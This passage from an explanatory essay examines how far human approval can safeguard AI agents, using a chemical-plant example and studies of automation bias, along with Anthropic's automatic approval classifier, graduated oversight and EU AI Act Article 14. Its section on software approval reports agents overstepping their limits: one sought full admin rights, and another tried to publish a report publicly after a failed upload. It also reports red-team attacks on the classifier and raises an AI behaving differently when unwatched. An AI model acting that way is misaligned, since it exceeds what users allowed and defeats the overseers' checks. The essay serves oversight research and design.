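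AI help can also make people repeat the AI's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans. Without AI help, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The groups and Claude made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

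Some people instead saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet with reasons for each. Others worked with Google's Gemini, which split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| Human accuracy | No help | Suggested answers | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
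| Unsafe plans by AI agents | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Splitting questions into parts slightly raised overall accuracy but made people much less likely to correct the AI. The share of unsafe plans that people missed rose from 10.3% to 15.1% with split questions, and to 18.8% with suggested answers. People did better on safe plans with this help, but an approval gate exists mainly to catch unsafe ones. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused all the difference. They also tried 260 set-ups for choosing automatically between the human's answer and the AI's. On average, these did 0.3 points worse than the better of the two alone.

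Without aid, people caught about nine in ten unsafe plans when judging was their whole task. The testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment blocked fewer than one in seven dangerous commands when the prompts interrupted other work. The materials differed too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with people judging better when judging is their main task.

The form of help seems to matter a great deal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people choosing which law a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options without recommending one, raised the odds of a correct choice about elevenfold compared with conventional explanations. The estimate is imprecise, and the plausible range runs from about fourfold to twenty-eightfold. If 20% of people had chosen correctly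 with conventional explanations, an elevenfold increase in the odds would bring that to about 73%. At the plant, this kind of help would show the engineer the gauge reading and the cleaning record side by side and leave the conclusion to the engineer.

People don't always act on the errors they notice. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI was wrong, slightly more than the 17% when it was right. An engineer may likewise feel uneasy about a request and approve it anyway, so the gate could offer a "not sure" button that keeps the valve shut and calls a colleague.

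The colleague should see the evidence before reading the AI's account of it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish much, but we would expect such similar scores if the critique had anchored everyone's judgement.

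### What a certified proof leaves to the human

Mathematics comes close to having an ideal judge. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Fatigue, threats and flattery have no effect on the program, and it can check a proof too long for any human to read. People can then know that the theorem is true without understanding how an AI found the proof.

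A human must still judge whether the formal statement matches what people intended. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the statement doesn't also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Definitions can cause subtler problems. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, because those numbers include no negatives, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what a reader expects.

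The plant's AI might similarly prove that its schedule never opens valves 12 and 13 together. This guarantees that the acid and the cleaning agent stay apart only if they can't meet any other way, such as through a hose someone has run between the tanks.

For safety, the equivalent of the statement is a description of the plant, a list of outcomes to prevent and a limit on how likely each may be. Engineers can compare the description with the actual pipes, but they have no comparable way to confirm that the list is complete. The limits depend on how much danger people will accept for the sake of production. No instrument can measure that, and the engineer may have no authority to decide it for the town. Carey and Everitt's definitions of vigilance and caution likewise depend on what the human truly values.

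A statement is usually easier to judge in mathematics because it is much shorter than its proof and uses terms that mathematicians have already defined. "Nobody gets hurt" is also short, but a formal version would have to specify who counts, over what period, and which injuries count as caused by the plant.

Even so, people may judge a specification better than they judge a request at four in the morning. Chemists, managers and residents can study it for months and test it by asking what it would permit. *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* suggests something similar for the written principles an AI is to follow. Carefully selected and trained people would deliberate about a series of questions, and an AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply in different scenarios. The people would review the draft and look for disagreements. At the plant,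 a scenario with a hose between the tanks would expose the flaw in the rule about valves 12 and 13. If the AI chooses all the scenarios, it may leave that one out, so the people who work with the pipes should add their own.

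## How far oversight of AI can rely on human approval

Before the plant's managers design its other safeguards, they have to decide how much protection to expect from the engineer. Suppose the AI makes twenty dangerous requests a year. An engineer who catches 95% of them lets one through, while one who catches only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study did, lets about 17 through. The first engineer might be an adequate safeguard against small leaks, but nobody should build a plant that depends on the second.

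Some researchers and companies want to keep human approval and help people do it better. Others would hand most approvals to software, require fewer approvals as an AI builds up a good record, or refuse to rely on human approval until somebody has shown that it works.

### Helping the operator judge

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the overseer, but they still want people to do it. They ask developers and employers to treat the operator's attention and skill as part of the system's design. At the plant, before seeing the AI's recommendation, the engineer might write down whether they would move any acid tonight. The screen could then show several plans instead of one to accept or reject, and prompt the engineer to state the assumption behind their approval. The plant would schedule breaks and rotate engineers between tasks.

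A compulsory break helps even if the engineer doesn't feel tired, but a question on the screen helps only if the engineer is alert enough to think about it. Measures like the break are probably more dependable, because tired people don't reliably notice that they are tired.

Software could also monitor the engineer. If they spend less and less time on each request but approve just as many, or take no longer over complicated requests than simple ones, they may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. An engineer who knows that the software measures reading time can also easily defeat it by leaving a request open unread for a while before approving it.

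The paper lists measures but doesn't estimate how many more errors people would catch with them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is more doubtful about how much such measures can help. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice if they had to make a preliminary decision first.

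| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planting dangerous requests as tests | Unread approval | Anthropic's study shows that planted requests can reveal how much people miss, but not that they make people more careful |
| Role separation, so that the approver gains nothing by approving | Pressure from targets and bonuses | Mitchell and colleagues recommend it without reporting a measured effect |
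| Recording a view before seeing the AI's | Automation bias | Green cites experiments in which it helped |
| Approving plans instead of steps | Approval fatigue | Anthropic found that users reject plans far more often than single requests, which doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch |
| Reversible defaults | Slips and mistakes that someone soon notices | Individual cases only. Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken 2022 order within minutes, but the firm still lost millions |
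| Limits no approval can lift | Any false approval that exceeds the limit | Individual cases only. Such limits stopped more than half of the same order |

The plant can at least use planted requests to estimate how reliably an engineer catches bad ones. If it sends one a week for ten weeks, an engineer who catches 90% will catch about nine, and one who catches 13.6% will catch one or two. The plant could then give an engineer who does poorly rest or retraining. Ten tests are too few, though, to distinguish an engineer who catches 95% from one who catches 99%. The control system must also keep the valve shut if the engineer approves a test.

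Only the last measure in the table works regardless of how the press came about. A mechanical lock that keeps valve 12 shut while the holding tank contains cleaning agent protects against both forged and coerced approvals. But its designers must have anticipated the danger, and a badly chosen limit could block a transfer the plant urgently needs.

### Why a second approver may add little

Adding a second approver can make a gate safer. If two engineers each miss 20% of dangerous requests, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

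But the same thing may mislead them both. Suppose that in 10% of dangerous requests a shared cause, such as an outdated cleaning record, blinds every engineer who looks. Each engineer still misses 20% overall, so they must miss a fraction q of the other 90%, where

0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2

This gives q = 0.111. The chance that both miss a dangerous request is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111², or about 11%.

| Number of approvers | All miss, independent errors | All miss, with the shared cause |
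|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The figure in the last column can't fall below 10%, however many engineers the plant adds. The plant would gain more by correcting the cleaning record.

The second engineer may also make the first less careful. If each relies on the other and misses 40% of dangerous requests instead of 20%, with the same shared cause, 20% will get past both, as many as one careful engineer would miss alone.

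A Citibank payment in August 2020 shows how several approvers can share an error. The bank handled payments to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. According to LexBlog, Citibank was supposed to send them $7.8 million in interest, but accidentally paid off loans that were not due for another three years. It sent nearly $900 million of its own money.

Three people had approved the payment. The trial judge found that one entered it in the bank's software, another checked it and a senior manager gave final approval. To pay the interest without repaying the loans, they had to direct the principal to an internal account, which meant changing three fields. All three people wrongly believed that changing one field was enough. The software warned them that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount, and they expected the interest to leave.

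The appeal court's opinion, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), kept the substance of these findings. It put the principal and interest owed to the lenders who refused to return the money at about $559 million. The trial judge had let those lenders keep the money, but the appeal court overturned that ruling in September 2022, two years after the payment.

All three saw on the screen what they thought a correct payment looked like, so they weren't necessarily careless. A fourth person who had learned the software the same way would probably have approved it too. The bank needed a different kind of check, such as comparing the outgoing total with the $7.8 million it meant to send.

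Likewise, the plant's second engineer should look at the tank or telephone the cleaning crew instead of rereading the AI's request, and should decide before learning what the first engineer chose. Even then, requiring two approvals will block more good transfers than requiring one. If each engineer independently refuses 5% of the good transfers, almost 10% will be blocked.

### Leaving routine approvals to software

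Anthropic lets software approve most of its coding agent's actions, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October 2026 it announced it would extend this automatic approval to new sessions in most of its Claude apps. The software is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

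The company gives examples from its own offices where blocking an agent's action was useful. In one, an employee asked an agent for read-only access to billing records, but the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public website. Software could recognise from the request and the command that both actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

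Apollo Research, an outside safety company, also found weaknesses when it attacked the software with artificial examples of harmful actions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the software, and the miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were designed to defeat the software, so these rates don't show how often it fails in ordinary work.

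Software can take over much of the engineer's work without removing most of the danger. Suppose it sends 18 of the year's 20 dangerous requests to the engineer as high-stakes and mistakes the other two for routine ones. With fewer requests to read, the engineer now catches 60% of the 18, and the software blocks one of the two it misclassified. About eight dangerous requests still get through, including about seven that the engineer approved.

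Anthropic's experiment used ordinary permission prompts, so it provides little evidence of how well the plant's engineers judge high-stakes requests. The plant still has to find that out. Reserving people for difficult decisions is a sensible use of their attention, but they may not make those decisions well.

### Relaxing approval as an AI proves reliable

Many developers and governments favour graduated oversight over a division of work fixed in advance. The AI starts under close supervision and gets more freedom as it proves reliable. At first, the plant's engineer would approve every transfer. Later they might approve a whole night's plan, then watch the AI work with a stop button to hand, and finally review samples of its work the next day. How much freedom the plant gave the AI would depend on what an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

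This avoids asking the engineer about thousands of harmless water transfers just because acid is dangerous. It also gives the supplier a reason to make the AI reliable, because a reliable AI is cheaper for the plant to use.

But earning that freedom could take years. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 transfers is dangerous, the plant would need about 30,000 transfers in a row without a dangerous one. At forty transfers a night, that would take just over two years. Most suppliers will have replaced the model by then, and the new one may fail in different ways. A perfect record with water would also be weak evidence that the AI can transfer acid safely.

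An AI might also behave well while people are checking and badly once they stop, so the plant should keep checking a random sample of transfers at every stage. The plant could return to full supervision after an accident or a change of model.

Once a stop button replaces required approval, the AI can open valve 12 if nobody responds. The plant should therefore relax approval first for actions whose effects it can undo. For a transfer that could release gas, even the largest realistic number of successes may not be enough to justify removing the approval requirement.

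### Showing that oversight works before relying on it

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. The documents generally assume that people can oversee algorithms, but Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't do so reliably. The policies may therefore make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a poor algorithm and point to the human as the safeguard. Green would require the agency to justify the algorithm before anyone uses it.

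Green's clearest example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that assesses the risk posed by criminal defendants. The court allowed judges to consider the software's scores if they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the software. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because software can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use it if it may not change any.

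Under Green's proposal, a government agency would first justify using an algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm was or how well people supervised it. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision requires. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision requires a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision follows clear rules, the algorithm can play the main role, and too much human involvement may make the results worse.

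If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would have to test the combination:

1. Members of the public use the algorithm in a laboratory, which quickly exposes common errors and possible remedies.
2. The people who will do the real job use it in another laboratory study.
3. The agency adopts it only if these tests suggest that it improves decisions and that people can oversee it.
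4. The agency continues to monitor how people use it.

The agency would publish its justification before adopting the algorithm, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve it. The starting assumption would be that human oversight doesn't work, and the agency would have to show otherwise.

Disasters may be too rare to provide this evidence. Simulated requests are only a partial substitute, but they would have exposed an approval gate as weak as the one in Anthropic's study. A supplier that can't show good results even in a simulator has given the plant no reason to rely on human approval.

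The proposal could also do harm if the plant compared the AI with perfection. If engineers working by hand cause two leaks a year, and an AI with a weak gate causes one, rejecting the AI would make the plant more dangerous. Green's standard accounts for this because the test is whether the algorithm improves on human decisions. However, most of Green's evidence concerns people who receive predictions, such as judges reading risk scores, and it may not apply to people who approve an agent's actions.

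### When the human catches few errors

Even if the plant's tests show that the engineer catches almost nothing the software misses, there is still a case for keeping a person in charge, because approval has purposes besides detecting errors.

The engineer has authority that the software lacks. Someone has to decide how much danger to the town is acceptable for the sake of a timely delivery, and the people at risk can reasonably want that to be an identifiable person. The engineer can also refuse for reasons nobody gave the AI, such as a school sports day downwind. If something goes wrong, an engineer or manager can explain the decision and face consequences, which a program can't do in a way that would satisfy the people it harmed.

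These are good reasons for human control, but none of them requires forty presses a night. A manager could exercise the same authority by approving the rules the AI works under. The engineer could have a standing right to refuse any transfer or switch the AI off. The company could name the person who is accountable for the whole arrangement.

Accountability can also protect the company. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for events they had little control over, and this protects the technology's reputation.

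Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which closely resembles the valve example:

1. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water while fixing a clogged pipe, and the reactor shut down automatically.
2. A relief valve opened as designed, then jammed, so water drained out of the system.
3. Emergency water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed this.
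4. The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from another tank, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps.

Newspapers blamed human error. The operators' decision did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. But they relied on misleading instruments in a control room that other people had designed. Managers had also tolerated the clogging problem for weeks and told workers to cut corners when testing the valves.

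The same thing happened more quickly after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled. The driver may have been looking down, but had not chosen either condition.

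Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. The case suggests that investigating carefully before assigning blame can protect operators.

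Shifting blame can also reduce how much a company spends on safety. Suppose a chemical sensor would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million accident from 2% to 1%. It would save $100,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying at $60,000 a year. But if the company expects the engineer's approval to move half the cost of an accident onto somebody else, the sensor would save the company only $50,000 a year, and the company won't buy it.

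A press therefore shouldn't settle who was responsible. The plant's log should record what the engineer could see, how long they had to decide, how many requests they had already handled, and which managers set those conditions. An engineer who ignored a clear warning would still be held responsible, but one who approved a request that hid the cleaning agent would not take the blame that belongs to the gate's designers.

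### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its independence and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

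- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

None of this generally requires an approval gate. A system that acts until somebody stops it could comply, though a regulator might argue that a stop button alone isn't enough for something as dangerous as an acid transfer.

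The closest thing to mandatory human approval is a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate checks prevent one person from simply signing after the other, but the same blurred photograph may still mislead both. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

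These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The two-person rule falls in this group, so it will apply from December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

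The article deals best with operators who lack information or trust the machine too much. It also helps with some accidental presses, because it requires that a person be able to reverse an output where appropriate, but this doesn't help when the result can't be undone, such as after an acid has reacted. Its requirement that oversight be effective could cover approval fatigue, although it sets no limit on how many requests a person may face.

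Article 14 has no specific provisions on forged approvals, threats from employers or outsiders, or operators who are drunk or drugged. The Act's separate rules on cybersecurity and its ban on certain manipulative systems fill some of these gaps. Article 14 also does not specify how to establish that a person can judge a plan too complicated to follow.

Proving a breach may be difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a court often can't tell whether automation bias affected a decision, because nobody knows what an unbiased person would have decided. They suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests don't easily fit a requirement for effective oversight. Planted requests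 could supply some of the missing evidence, because the testers know the right answer to each one.

The 2026 amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps to decide which systems are high-risk. According to its preamble, an AI performs a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, but not if it only automates work or optimises performance. Article 14's protection of the plant's engineer may therefore depend partly on whether the supplier describes the AI as a way to prevent leaks or to move acid more efficiently.
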